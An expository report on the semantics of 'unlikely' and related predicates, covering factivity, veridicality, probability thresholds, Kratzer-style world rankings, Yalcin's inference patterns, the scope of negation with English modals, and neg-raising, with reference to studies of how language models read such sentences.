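# Negation and modality in language understanding, and why "unlikely" is hard for language models

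## What a negative non-factive predicate is

In the sentence "It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights", the word "unlikely" is a negative non-factive predicate. It takes a whole clause as its argument, expresses doubt about that clause, and leaves open whether it is true. "Doubtful" and "improbable" belong to the same group. These adjectives each combine a negation with a judgement of probability. Several language models from 2023 handled them noticeably worse than a plain "not".

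The example comes from Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, a study of how models answer questions about short texts. The Zogloxians are an invented people, so neither a person nor a model can rely on prior knowledge of them, and any conclusion has to come from the sentence. A reader may conclude that, going by what the speaker knows, the chances are low that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. The sentence does not establish whether they did, although many readers will be tempted to conclude that they didn't. The correct answer to "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" is therefore that the text gives no answer. The same reply is correct after "The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights", but that sentence at least rules out women's rights as one of their causes, which the sentence with "unlikely" does not.

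### Entailment, presupposition and implicature

Here p stands for the clause "the Zogloxians fought for women's rights" and not-p for its denial. A sentence can support a conclusion such as p in several ways, which differ in how firmly they commit the speaker to it.

Sentence A entails sentence B if no possible situation makes A true and B false. For example, "John killed Harry" entails "Harry died". *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions* (Karttunen, 1971) uses a looser relation, in which A implies B if anyone who asserts A ought to believe B. This relation concerns the speaker's commitments, which may be false, and the difference will matter for "impossible".

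A presupposition is something the speaker takes for granted while making some other point. Someone who says "It is odd that Bill is alone" takes it as given that Bill is alone and comments on that fact. The presupposition remains when the speaker denies the sentence or turns it into a question, so "It isn't odd that Bill is alone" and "Is it odd that Bill is alone?" both still presuppose that he is. Logicians say that A presupposes B if B is true whenever A is either true or false. Karttunen found that definition of little help to linguists. He offered a practical one instead, though he wasn't very happy with it, in which A presupposes B if anyone who asserts, denies or questions A ought to believe B.

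An implicature is weaker than either. The speaker's choice of words suggests it, but the speaker can take it back without contradiction. Karttunen discusses such cases as "invited inferences". Most people who hear that John's wooden leg didn't keep him from dancing with Mary infer that he danced with her. But the speaker can add "but her husband did", which means that John didn't dance with her, without withdrawing anything in the original sentence.

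### Factive, non-factive and antiveridical predicates

In their 1970 paper *Fact*, the linguists Kiparsky and Kiparsky sorted English predicates into two lists. "Significant", "odd", "tragic" and "regret" are factive, meaning that the speaker presupposes that the complement, the clause the predicate takes as its argument, is true. "Likely", "possible", "seem" and "believe" are non-factive. Their case was partly grammatical. One can say "The fact that the dog barked during the night is significant", but not "The fact that the dog barked during the night is likely". The grammar doesn't always match the meaning, and the Kiparskys themselves list "know" and "realize" as verbs that are factive in meaning but take some of the constructions of non-factives.

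The Kiparskys' non-factive list also contains "true" and "false", because their criterion is presupposition. A speaker who says "It is true that John is ill" asserts that John is ill but does not take it for granted. A predicate can therefore be non-factive in their sense and still settle whether its complement is true. Many writers use the term more narrowly, for predicates that leave the matter open. The rest of this report uses the narrower sense because it fits "unlikely".

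The separate terms "veridical" and "nonveridical" describe whether an expression entails its complement, regardless of whether it presupposes it. They come from the theory of veridicality that Giannakidou developed in *Polarity Sensitivity as (Non)Veridical Dependency* (1998) to explain where words such as "any" and "ever" can occur. An expression F is veridical if "F p" entails p, and nonveridical if it does not. A nonveridical expression is also antiveridical if "F p" entails not-p. "It is true that" is veridical, "it is false that" is antiveridical, and "it is likely that" is nonveridical but not antiveridical.

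Two tests classify most of these predicates. The first is to negate the main clause. "Mary didn't realize that it was raining" still commits the speaker to the claim that it was raining, so "realize" is factive. "It is not true that it was raining" commits the speaker to the opposite claim, so "true" is not factive. The second test is to add a continuation. After "The historian believes that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights", a speaker can add either "and in fact they did" or "but in fact they did not" without contradiction. After "The historian knows that they fought for women's rights", only "and in fact they did" is consistent. After "It is false that they fought for women's rights", adding "but in fact they did" is a contradiction.

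The continuation test can wrongly class "unlikely" with "false", because "It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, but in fact they did" sounds wrong coming from one speaker. Some examples in *述語の断定性と補文の文性* (柏本 1981), an article in Japanese on English predicates, help to show why this is a mistake. "John believes it isn't raining in Chicago, but it is raining there" is natural, but it becomes odd when "I believe" replaces "John believes". Believing something doesn't make it true, so the oddity comes from the speaker vouching for two incompatible views at once. An impersonal "it is unlikely" gives the speaker's own estimate, so it clashes with "in fact they did" in the same way.

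There are two ways to avoid this. One is to weaken the continuation. "It is unlikely that they did, but they may have" sounds natural, while "It is false that they did, but they may have" is odd. The other is to put the estimate in the past, as in "It was unlikely that the Zogloxians would win the vote, but in fact they did". Replacing "unlikely" with "impossible" makes this sentence contradictory, at least on a literal reading.

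Speakers do not divide predicates as sharply as these definitions do. In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser ran six experiments on 20 predicates. In one, participants read questions such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?", asked by a person named Carol, and rated on a slider from 0 to 1 whether Carol was certain that Julian dances salsa. If "discover" presupposes its complement, Carol should be certain. The ratings of the 266 participants rose gradually from predicate to predicate, with no natural place to separate factive predicates from the rest. "Know" and "be annoyed" were rated highest and "discover" averaged 0.78, but "acknowledge", "hear" and "inform", which linguists usually count as only sometimes factive, were rated at least as high as the supposedly factive "reveal". A version with yes-or-no answers produced nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation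 of 0.983), so the slider did not cause this pattern.

Some of the unclarity comes from the definitions. Some linguists require only that a factive predicate presuppose its complement, while others require that it also entail it. "Make clear" meets the first requirement but not the second, since Joan can make clear that the groom is unreliable and be wrong about him. Zhu (2026), in *Suspending Factivity*, points to a similar split among verbs. "Regret" and "realize" can follow the report of a false belief, as when a man who wrongly thinks he has killed someone "realizes" that he is a murderer, but "know" cannot. Even "know" has apparent counterexamples. Degen and Tonhauser cite the sentence "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", whose writer then explains that bacteria cause them. These cases blur the line between "know" and verbs like "announce". They have little bearing on "unlikely",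 and none of the 20 predicates expressed doubt.

### Epistemic modality

Unlike "false", "unlikely" also expresses a degree of possibility. Epistemic modality is the expression of how possible, probable or certain something is, given what someone knows. Semanticists usually describe it using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. On the textbook account, p must be so if it holds in every world compatible with what the speaker knows, might be so if it holds in at least one, and is impossible if it holds in none. "Likely" and "unlikely" also require a measure of probability, since they concern the weight of the worlds in which p holds.

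Deontic modality concerns what rules or norms require or permit, and the relevant worlds are those in which people comply. It uses many of the same words as epistemic modality. For example, "must" is epistemic in "Agatha must be the murderer" and deontic in "Agatha must go to jail". "It is unlikely that" has only the epistemic use.

Possible worlds show why "impossible" implies that p is false but "unlikely" does not. Let K be the set of worlds compatible with the speaker's knowledge, P the set of worlds where p is true, and w the actual world. What a person knows is true, so w is always in K. If p is impossible, K and P have no world in common, so w is not in P and p is false. If p is merely unlikely, the worlds in P have a small share of the probability within K, and w may still be one of them. Giannakidou makes a related point in *Inquisitive assertions and nonveridicality* about sentences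 with modal verbs, which she groups with questions because both convey a state of knowledge that leaves both p and not-p possible.

The argument depends on K containing only what the speaker actually knows. A speaker who is mistaken about what they know can sincerely call something true "impossible". Karttunen's looser relation covers this case, since a speaker who says "It is impossible that p" ought to believe not-p even if p turns out to be true. It also matters whose knowledge is involved. "It is certain that Sheila left with Max" commits the speaker to her having left with him, as Karttunen observes, but "Bill is certain that Sheila left with Max" doesn't. Similarly, "Bill considers it impossible that p" leaves p open.

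### One clause under seven predicates

The table puts p under seven predicates. "Impossible" has its epistemic sense, with the speaker's knowledge as the basis.

| Sentence | Does p follow? | Does not-p follow? | Which is suggested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The historian knows that p | Yes | No | p, which already follows |
| The historian believes that p | No | No | p, if the reader trusts the historian |
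| It is likely that p | No | No | p |
| It is unlikely that p | No | No | not-p |
| The historian doubts that p | No | No | not-p, if the reader trusts the historian |
| It is impossible that p | No | Yes | not-p, which already follows |
| It is false that p | No | Yes | not-p, which already follows |

Anyone who records only what follows from "likely" and "unlikely" will give them the same entry, although a speaker who swapped them would badly mislead the audience. The two words differ only in the last column, which mixes two kinds of suggestion.

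With "believe" and "doubt", the suggestion depends on a third party, because the historian's state of mind is evidence about the Zogloxians only to the extent that the historian is a good judge of them. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts, in *The Pragmatic Complexity of Veridicality Assessment*, give the example of a newspaper report that a company said its profits were up. How much a reader concludes about the profits depends on how much the reader trusts the company, which no dictionary entry for "say" can supply. They argue that such conclusions are inherently uncertain, and that an account of how people understand text has to accept that.

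"Unlikely" favours not-p without any such intermediate step, because its literal meaning is that p is improbable. The reader adds only the inference from "probably not" to "not", which is at most an implicature, since adding "but they may have" cancels it.

### Which words belong to the class

Basmov and colleagues define negative non-factives as non-factive predicates "expressing strong doubt", such as "unlikely", "doubtful" and "improbable". But in their overview of modality and their discussion of results, they list "impossible" alongside "unlikely". They classify negative non-factives as epistemic modality in the overview, together with "could" and "might", and as negative constructions in the experimental design, next to plain "not". They explain the two classifications by saying that these words combine modality and negation, which seems right.

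The negativity of these predicates affects grammar as well as meaning. "It is unlikely that the Zogloxians ever fought" is grammatical, but "It is likely that the Zogloxians ever fought" is not. Both predicates are nonveridical, so the contrast must come from something more specific, most obviously the negation inside "unlikely". "Doubt" behaves the same way, although it has no negative prefix. "I doubt that Bill ever left" is grammatical, but "I hope that Bill ever left" is not.

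Combining modality and negation doesn't always leave p open, though. Karttunen treats "possible" as expressing a necessary condition, so "It is not possible that p" commits the speaker to not-p, while "It is possible that p" commits the speaker to nothing. "Impossible" amounts to "not possible", so it is antiveridical. It still differs from "false", because someone who denies that p is impossible admits only that p might be true, whereas someone who denies that p is false accepts p. With "unlikely", neither "It is unlikely that p" nor its denial commits the speaker to p or to not-p.

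This grouping has a precedent in Hooper's *On assertive predicates* (1975), which classifies predicates by whether they are factive and by whether the speaker asserts their complement. The non-factive, non-assertive class, as 柏本 reproduces it, contains "be (un)likely", "be (im)possible", "doubt" and "deny", with "likely" and "unlikely" sharing a single entry. The test for assertion is whether the complement can move to the front, as in "The wizard will deny your request, I think". Ending such a sentence with "it's likely" or "it's impossible" gives a bad result. The class is sensible for that purpose, because a speaker using any of these predicates neither asserts the complement nor takes it for granted. But it groups "likely" with "unlikely" and "unlikely" with "impossible", so it cannot show whether a predicate counts for or against the truth of its complement, or how strongly.

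In the narrower sense of "non-factive", "impossible" doesn't belong with the negative non-factives. Misclassifying it is harmless for the question that Basmov and colleagues asked their models, because a reader can't learn from either "unlikely" or "impossible" what the Zogloxians did fight for, and a model should decline to answer in both cases. The mistake matters for the question "Did the Zogloxians fight for women's rights?", where a flat "no" is correct after "impossible" but too strong after "unlikely".

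## Likely, not likely and unlikely on a scale of probability

How much doubt "unlikely" expresses depends on how low a probability must be for the word to apply. No dictionary gives a figure, just as none gives a minimum height for "tall". Both "likely" and "tall" are gradable adjectives, meaning that they describe something that comes in degrees, so speakers can say "more likely" and "very likely" just as they say "taller" and "very tall". In *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, Klecha counted such forms in the spoken part of a large corpus of American English. About 18 percent of the uses of "likely" were comparatives, twice the average for the ordinary gradable adjectives he searched. For "possible" the figure was 0.18 percent, close to the average for adjectives like "dead" and "pregnant". He concludes that "possible", unlike "likely", isn't gradable.

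### Two thresholds

"Ann is taller than Bob" compares two heights, while "Ann is tall" compares Ann's height with a standard set by the context, so a tall child may be shorter than a short adult. *Confidence Reports*, by Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood, explains that many semanticists attribute this standard to a silent element attached to the bare adjective, and then proposes an alternative. If "likely" works like "tall", its standard is a threshold on probability.

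Let Pr(p) be the probability of p given what the speaker knows, t the threshold for "likely" and u the threshold for "unlikely", where u is no higher than t.

- "It is likely that p" is true when Pr(p) is above t.
- "It is unlikely that p" is true when Pr(p) is below u.

"It is not likely that p" is then true whenever Pr(p) is at or below t. This makes "not likely" the contradictory of "likely", meaning that exactly one of the two is true for any p. If u is lower than t, "likely" and "unlikely" are contraries. They cannot both be true, because no probability is both above t and below u, but both are false when the probability is between the two thresholds. "Unlikely" entails "not likely", since any probability below u is also below t, but "not likely" doesn't entail "unlikely".

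Suppose that Ann has a 40 percent chance of winning an election, Bob 35 percent and Cy 25 percent, and that the threshold t for "likely" is 0.5 and the threshold u for "unlikely" is 0.3. None of them is likely to win, but only Cy is unlikely to. Ann's and Bob's chances fall between u and t, so "Ann is not likely to win" is true and "Ann is unlikely to win" is false.

A test that Romoli and Mandelkern's *What's not to like* applies to "like" and "dislike" supports the gap between "likely" and "unlikely". One can't sensibly say that a whole number isn't even and isn't odd either. But one can say that Fred doesn't like Marie's being hired and doesn't dislike it either, because he may be indifferent. Similarly, one can reasonably say "Ann isn't likely to win, but she isn't unlikely to win either" about a front-runner at 40 percent. Hearers often take "not likely" to mean "unlikely" anyway, but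 this comes from how people interpret negated predicates, and the speaker can cancel it.

None of this settles the size of the gap. One could define "unlikely that p" as "likely that not-p", which puts u at 1 − t. If t is 0.6, u is 0.4, and Ann is still barely in the gap. If t is 0.5, u is also 0.5, so the gap shrinks to a single point and the front-runner is unlikely to win. So "unlikely" is a contrary of "likely" only to the extent that speakers set the threshold for "likely" above 0.5 or the threshold for "unlikely" below it.

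### What follows from "unlikely"

Under the threshold analysis, "unlikely" has two properties wherever the thresholds lie, as long as they stay fixed and u is above zero. Both depend on additivity, the rule that if p and q can't both be true, the probability of "p or q" is the probability of p plus the probability of q.

"Unlikely" is downward monotone, which means that if p is unlikely, so is anything that entails p. Suppose q entails p. The worlds where p is true then divide into those where q is also true and those where it isn't, so Pr(p) = Pr(q) + Pr(p and not q). No probability is negative, so Pr(q) is at most Pr(p), and if Pr(p) is below u, Pr(q) is too. For example, if it is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, it is also unlikely that they fought for women's rights and won.

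People sometimes judge "p and q" more likely than p alone, which the rules of probability don't allow. Holliday and Icard (2013) discuss this finding, from Tversky and Kahneman, in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*. The usual response is to treat the judgment as a reasoning error that doesn't affect what "likely" means. Cariani and colleagues design their semantics so that "p and q is more likely than p" is never true, but "Ann thinks that p and q is more likely than p" can be.

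The other property is that "unlikely" is not closed under "or", which means that p and q can each be unlikely when "p or q" is not. If u is 0.3, a fair die is unlikely to land on any given face, since each has a probability of 1/6, but it is certain to land on one of them. Lowering the threshold doesn't prevent this, because for any u above zero, a fair lottery with one winner and more than 1/u tickets gives each ticket a probability below u, and one of them still wins.

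"Unlikely" differs from "impossible" and "false" in how it combines with "or". If p and q are both impossible, "p or q" is impossible too, and the same holds for "false". But if p and q are both unlikely, "p or q" may be likely. A fair die is unlikely to land on any given face, which gives six true sentences, one per face. A reader who turns every "unlikely" into "not" will conclude from them that the die lands on no face. Each step looks harmless because it has only a one in six chance of being wrong, but the six conclusions can't all be true.

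"Likely" has the reverse properties. It is upward monotone, so whatever a likely proposition entails is also likely. It is not closed under "and". For each face of the die, it is likely that the die will not land on that face, but it must land on one of the six.

### Why "anyone" and "ever" can follow "unlikely"

Monotonicity explains why "ever" can follow "unlikely" but not "likely", although both are nonveridical. "Anyone" behaves the same way, as in "It is unlikely that anyone will ever find out".

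Linguists call "ever", and "anyone" in this use, negative polarity items because they need a negative or similar environment. On the theory that Romoli and Mandelkern adopt from Gajewski and Chierchia, that environment has to be downward monotone, which means that it reverses entailments. One common explanation is that "anyone" widens the range of people under consideration. "Someone from the office will find out" entails "Someone will find out", with no restriction on who. "Unlikely" reverses the entailment. If it is unlikely that someone, whoever it may be, will find out, it is unlikely that someone from the office will. Widening the range therefore strengthens a claim with "unlikely", which gives the speaker a reason to do it, but weakens a claim with "likely". "Not likely" is also downward monotone, and "It is not likely that anyone will ever find out" is fine too.

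Strong items such as "in years" and "until tomorrow" can appear in fewer contexts than weak items like "ever". On the same theory, weak items depend only on the literal meaning, whereas strong items also depend on presuppositions and implicatures. "James isn't certain that Marie has been here in years" is bad because the sentence suggests that James considers it possible that she has been here, and "possible" isn't downward monotone. By the same reasoning, a speaker who chooses "unlikely" over "impossible" can suggest that p is still possible, and where hearers draw that inference, "ever" should be acceptable with "unlikely" and "in years" less acceptable.

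Klecha argues that the scale for "likely" has no endpoints, partly because "completely likely" and "It is more likely that Obama will be reelected than that 2+2=5" are both odd. If he is right, impossible propositions are not on the scale, and "It is unlikely that Ann will both win and lose" is odd rather than true, even though winning and losing entails winning. "Unlikely" is then downward monotone only for propositions with some chance of being true. If this restriction is a presupposition, it shouldn't stop "unlikely" from licensing "ever", because presuppositions don't affect the licensing of weak negative polarity items.

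### Ranking worlds instead of measuring them

The threshold analysis assumes that propositions have numerical probabilities. Many semanticists were reluctant to assume this because people talked about what was likely long before anyone had a mathematical theory of probability. Angelika Kratzer's influential account uses a ranking of possible worlds instead of numbers. Marushak's *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* explains the ranking. The context supplies a set of propositions describing the normal course of events, and world w ranks at least as high as world v if every one of those propositions that is true in v is also true in w. On this account, a proposition p is at least as likely as q if, for every world where q is true, some world where p is true ranks at least as high. "Likely" can then mean "more likely than not", and "unlikely" can mean "less likely than not".

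Semanticists call one consequence of this rule the disjunction problem. If p is at least as likely as q and at least as likely as r, then every q-world and every r-world has a p-world ranked at least as high. Every world where "q or r" is true is a q-world or an r-world, so by this rule p is also at least as likely as "q or r".

In the election, Ann is at least as likely to win as Bob, and at least as likely as Cy. By Kratzer's rule, she is therefore at least as likely to win as "Bob or Cy", although her chance is 40 percent and their combined chance is 60 percent. Marushak uses an even plainer case, a coin toss. Heads is at least as likely as heads, and at least as likely as tails, so by the same rule heads should be at least as likely as "heads or tails", which is certain.

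If the six outcomes of the die are equally normal, the world where it lands on one has the same rank as each of the other five. Landing on one is therefore as likely as not landing on one, and no face is unlikely. More generally, if the number of worlds is finite and any two can be compared, p is unlikely on this rule only when none of the top-ranked worlds is a p-world. If that is true of p and of q, it is also true of "p or q", so "unlikely" becomes closed under "or", like "impossible". It is still downward monotone, however, so we can't use the behaviour of "ever" to choose between the two accounts.

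Seth Yalcin and Daniel Lassiter used such results to argue for a semantics based on probability. In their semantics, p is at least as likely as q when Pr(p) is at least as great as Pr(q). This avoids the disjunction problem because the chances of Bob and Cy add up. Lassiter's *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure* went further by putting "possible", "likely" and "certain" on a single scale from 0 to 1. "Possible" requires a probability above 0, "certain" requires a probability of 1, and "likely" requires a probability that meets a threshold, which varies with the context.

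Klecha disputes that likelihood and certainty share a single scale. If Paul's victory couldn't be less likely, his defeat couldn't be more likely. But if Obama's victory couldn't be less certain, his defeat couldn't be less certain either, so the two words seem to measure different things. Klecha still gives "likely" an additive measure and combines it with Kratzer's treatment of "if", in which the if-clause narrows the set of worlds under consideration. The disjunction problem is therefore an objection to one way of ranking propositions, and it leaves most of Kratzer's theory of modality intact.

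### How far a ranking can go

Holliday and Icard showed that a small change to the rule lets a ranking of worlds avoid the disjunction problem. Under the changed rule, p is at least as likely as q if each q-world can be paired with a p-world that ranks at least as high, without using any p-world twice. The single world where the die lands on one can't be paired with all five worlds where it doesn't, so the rule correctly makes each face less likely than not.

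With only three worlds in the election, ranked Ann, Bob, Cy, the revised rule doesn't settle whether Ann is more likely to win than not. This is right, because that ranking fits chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent as well as it fits 60, 25 and 15. A finer division of the possibilities does settle it. If there are 20 equally normal worlds, and Ann wins in eight, Bob in seven and Cy in five, then each world where Ann wins can be paired with a different world where she loses. The 12 worlds where she loses can't all be paired with different worlds where she wins, so she is less likely to win than not. On Kratzer's original rule, all three candidates would tie with one another and with "Bob or Cy".

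Holliday and Icard also asked how much of probability theory ordinary judgements support. The sentence "It is at least as likely that Brazil or Qatar will win the World Cup as that the U.S. or Qatar will" seems equivalent to the same sentence without Qatar, and participants in a preliminary online study unanimously agreed. The principle behind this is qualitative additivity, which lets one remove what two propositions have in common before comparing them. It is weaker than ordinary additivity because it concerns only which proposition is more likely, not by how much.

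The simplest case that separates the two needs five outcomes. In an adaptation of a 1959 result by Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, Holliday and Icard consider four claims about who will win:

- Argentina or England is more likely than China or Denmark.
- Brazil or China is more likely than Argentina or Denmark.
- Denmark is more likely than Argentina or China.
- Argentina, China or Denmark is more likely than Brazil or England.

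These claims are consistent with qualitative additivity, but no assignment of probabilities makes them all true. Together, the "more likely" sides include Argentina, China and Denmark twice each and Brazil and England once each. The other sides include the same countries the same number of times, so the two totals are equal, but the claims require the first to be larger. Few English speakers would notice the conflict, and Holliday and Icard conclude that intuitions about what follows from what can't justify full numerical probability.

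Marushak objects that the pairing rule fails when there are infinitely many possibilities. In the counterexample, someone knows that the number of stars is finite but has no idea of its upper limit, and every number is equally normal. Each number n can be paired with 2n, so "The number of stars is even" comes out at least as likely as a tautology, and should therefore be likely. But the odd and even numbers can also be paired one to one, so an even number is no more likely than an odd one. Holliday and Icard exclude such cases by banning infinite sequences of worlds in which each ranks at least as high as the one before. Marushak argues that probability doesn't need this ban, since an additive measure can assign a probability of zero to each number and still assign one half to "even".

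This is a problem for a general theory, although it doesn't matter for elections and dice. Cariani and colleagues suggest using different structures for different phrases. On their account, "It is likely that it will rain" requires only an ordering, while phrases such as "85% likely" or "three times more likely" require numbers. That seems to suit "unlikely", which people use confidently without having a number in mind.

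### Yalcin's patterns for "probably"

Much of this debate relies on a list of inference patterns that Yalcin published in 2010, some of which seem clearly valid and others clearly invalid. Holliday and Icard reproduce most of the list. They define "probably p" as "p is more likely than not-p", which in terms of probability means Pr(p) is above 1/2. The table gives the main patterns, with a proof or a counterexample for each.

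| Pattern | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probably p, so not probably not-p | Yes | If Pr(p) is above 1/2, Pr(not-p) is below it |
| Probably p and q, so probably p and probably q | Yes | "p and q" entails each part, so neither part is less probable |
| Probably p, so probably p or q | Yes | p entails "p or q" |
| Must p, so probably p | Yes | If p holds in every world, Pr(p) is 1 |
| Probably p, so possibly p | Yes | If p holds in no world, Pr(p) is 0 |
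| q is at least as likely as p, and probably p, so probably q | Yes | Pr(q) is at least Pr(p), which is above 1/2 |
| q is at least as likely as p, and p as not-p, so q is at least as likely as not-q | Yes | Pr(q) is at least Pr(p), which is at least 1/2 |
| p is at least as likely as q, and as r, so p is at least as likely as "q or r" | No | Ann has 40 percent, Bob and Cy together 60 |
| p is at least as likely as not-p, so p is at least as likely as q | No | Heads has 1/2, "heads or tails" has 1 |
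| Probably p, so p is at least as likely as q | No | For a die, "at most four" has 2/3, "at most five" has 5/6 |

Kratzer's original rule makes all three invalid patterns valid. It also makes a valid one invalid, the inference from "q is at least as likely as p" and "probably p" to "probably q". Suppose Ann and Bob are tied as the most normal winners and Cy is an outsider. "Ann or Bob will win" is probable. "Ann will win" ranks equally high, because the best world where Ann wins is as good as the best world where Bob wins. But "Ann will win" also ties with its negation, "Bob or Cy will win", so it isn't probable.

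Yalcin's list also covers conditionals. From "If Savir goes to the party, Ashwin will go" and "Savir will probably go", it follows that Ashwin will probably go, as long as the conditional is certain, because Ashwin then goes in every world where Savir does. If the conditional is only probable, the inference can fail. For example, Savir may have a 60 percent chance of going, and Ashwin a 60 percent chance if Savir goes and none if he doesn't. Ashwin's overall chance is then 36 percent. The names Savir and Ashwin come from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), which turns the patterns into test questions for language models.

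Several of the valid patterns, such as the inference from "probably p and q" to "probably p", hold at any fixed threshold because they rely only on one proposition being at least as probable as another. The inference from "probably p" to "not probably not-p" does depend on the threshold. It fails if "probably" means a probability of at least 0.5, as Hasan and colleagues define it, because a fair coin will then probably land heads and probably land tails. A threshold below 1/2 allows more such counterexamples.

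### Whether the thresholds move

There is some evidence that the threshold for "probably" drops below 1/2. *Talking about probability* (2015) describes an experiment with 425 participants about an imaginary game show with two to five candidates. For each correct answer, the host added balls with the candidate's name to an urn, and a ball drawn at the end decided the winner. Participants saw how many of the 100 balls belonged to candidate A and judged sentences such as "The winner is probably candidate A". When A had 40 balls, they accepted this sentence more often if there were more candidates.

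The same study derives a threshold for "probable" from what would make the word useful. A speaker can either call an outcome probable or stay silent, and wants the hearer's estimate of its probability to be at least as high as the speaker's own or, failing that, close to it. With n outcomes, a hearer who is told nothing expects a probability of 1/n. A hearer who is told that the outcome is probable, with threshold θ, expects (1 − θ)/n + θ. If the threshold is very high, the speaker has to stay silent too often, and if it is very low, the word gives the hearer too little information. The best threshold is about 0.63 for two outcomes, 0.47 for three and 0.31 for five. Predictions from an approximate version of this model, which let speakers vary around the best threshold, correlated at 0.94 with the participants' judgements, compared with 0.88 for a simpler rule with a threshold of 1/n.

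However, participants may have been responding to A's lead over the nearest rival. A's rivals always shared the remaining balls equally, so with 40 balls, A was behind a single rival who had 60 but far ahead of four rivals who had 15 each. A's lead would therefore also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't show that the number of alternatives matters. The two explanations could lead to different predictions for an election at 40, 35 and 25 percent, which has three candidates but only a narrow lead.

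A threshold that changes with the number of outcomes also conflicts with Yalcin's patterns. Suppose A has 35 balls in a game with five candidates. A is probably the winner, since 0.35 is above the derived threshold of 0.31 for five outcomes. But A is also probably not the winner if "A wins" and "A doesn't win" are treated as two outcomes, since 0.65 is above the threshold of 0.63 for two.

The study didn't test "unlikely", but a shifting threshold would cause a similar problem there. Suppose Ann has a 40 percent chance of winning a contest against four men with 15 percent each. Someone comparing Ann with the men as a group might say that a woman is unlikely to win, while someone comparing all five candidates individually might deny that Ann is unlikely to win. Ann's winning entails that a woman wins, so downward monotonicity appears to fail. This apparent failure arises only because the standard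 changed between the two sentences, just as "tall" can seem to produce a contradiction when the comparison shifts from children to adults.

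## Negation combined with modals and belief verbs

In "It is not likely that she left", "not" applies to the judgement of probability, while in "It is likely that she did not leave", it applies to the leaving. If "likely" requires a probability above some threshold greater than 0.5, the first claim is weaker, because it is also true when she is about as likely to have left as not. But English speakers tend to hear "not likely" as "likely not", though they never take "It is not certain that she left" to mean that she certainly didn't.

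### Scope and duality

The scope of an operator such as "not" or "might" is the part of the sentence's meaning that it applies to. In "She might not be home", "might" applies to "she is not home", so the sentence means that it is possible she is not home. In "She cannot be home", "not" applies to "she can be home", so the sentence means that it is not possible she is home, which is a much stronger denial. Word order doesn't reveal the difference, because "not" follows the modal in both sentences.

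Possibility and necessity are duals, meaning that one can define each from the other with two negations. Something is possible exactly when its denial isn't necessary, and necessary exactly when its denial isn't possible. Moving a negation across one of these modals therefore exchanges one for the other:

- "Not possible that p" is equivalent to "necessary that not-p".
- "Not necessary that p" is equivalent to "possible that not-p".

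Someone who sees a dark house can conclude either "She can't be home" or "She must not be home". Negation takes wide scope over the modal in "can't" and narrow scope in "must not", but the two sentences are equivalent by duality. Reversing the scope while keeping the same modal is a much bigger mistake, because it can turn "perhaps not" into "certainly not".

It is easy to make that mistake with "may not". "The members may not vote" can mean that some members might not vote, that they are allowed to abstain (with stress on "not"), or that they are barred from voting. "May" has scope over "not" in the first two readings, but "not" has scope over "may" in the third. The table gives the usual scope for the common English modals.

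| Form | Epistemic use | Deontic use |
|---|---|---|
| may not | Possible that not: "She may not be home" | Usually a ban: "You may not leave" |
| might not | Possible that not: "She might not be home" | Rare |
| cannot | Not possible that: "She can't be home" | A ban: "You can't leave" |
| could not | Usually not possible that: "She couldn't have known" | A past ban: "We couldn't leave before noon" |
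| must not | Necessary that not: "She must not be home" | A ban: "You must not leave" |
| need not | Not necessary that: "It need not be true" | No obligation: "You need not leave" |
| does not have to | Not necessary that: "It doesn't have to be true" | No obligation: "You don't have to leave" |
| should not | Expected that not: "It shouldn't take long" | Advice against: "You shouldn't leave" |

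"Must" and "need" both express necessity, but "must" takes scope over "not" and "need" takes scope under it. The same contrast appears when the negation is in the subject, so the position of "not" can't explain it. "Nobody must leave" means that everyone has to stay, while "Nobody need leave" means only that leaving is optional. Many linguists therefore treat "must" as a positive polarity item, a word that normally isn't interpreted within the scope of a negation in its own clause. The auxiliary "need", like "ever", is a negative polarity item, so "You need leave" is ungrammatical. These labels describe the pattern without fully explaining it. "Must" and "have to" mean nearly the same thing but differ in scope, so meaning alone can't determine scope, and learners probably have to learn how each word behaves separately.

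A similar restriction applies to "probably" but not to "probable". "It is not probable that she left" is ordinary English, because "probable" is the main predicate and "not" can negate it like any other. "Probably" is an adverb that qualifies the speaker's claim, and it normally takes scope over a negation in the same clause, so "She probably didn't leave" is fine but "She didn't probably leave" sounds odd. "Not probably" occurs mainly in corrections, such as "not probably, definitely". The formula "not probably not-p" in Yalcin's list of inference patterns therefore needs the adjective in natural English. The negative forms also differ in meaning. "It is improbable that the Zogloxians won" leaves open whether they won, but "Improbably, the Zogloxians won" commits the speaker to the claim that they did.

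### How "not likely" comes to mean "likely not"

Linguists call the shift from "not likely" to "likely not" neg-raising. Similarly, "I don't think it will rain" conveys "I think it won't", and "Bill doesn't want Mary to leave" conveys that he wants her to stay. Laurence Horn's list of neg-raising predicates, reproduced in Gajewski's thesis *Neg-Raising* (2005), includes words of opinion ("think", "believe"), perception ("seem"), intention ("want", "plan") and obligation ("should", "be supposed to"). It also includes "be likely" and "be probable". "Know", "say" and "certain" don't behave this way.

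Speakers can cancel the stronger reading, but it is distinct from the literal one. Romoli and Mandelkern show this for "like" with a test that uses "or". "Either John is in France or he is in Paris" is odd because being in Paris is one way of being in France. If "Fred doesn't like that Marie got the job" meant only that he lacks a positive attitude, adding "or he doesn't care" would be odd for the same reason, but it sounds fine. The test gives the same result for "likely". "Either it isn't likely that she left or it's a toss-up" is acceptable, even though a toss-up is literally a case in which it isn't likely that she left.

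Strong polarity items such as "until tomorrow" provide another test for neg-raising. They can occur in the complement of a negated neg-raising predicate, as in "Bill doesn't think Mary will leave until tomorrow", but not after most other negated predicates. For example, "Bill didn't claim that Mary would leave until tomorrow" is ungrammatical if "until tomorrow" modifies "leave".

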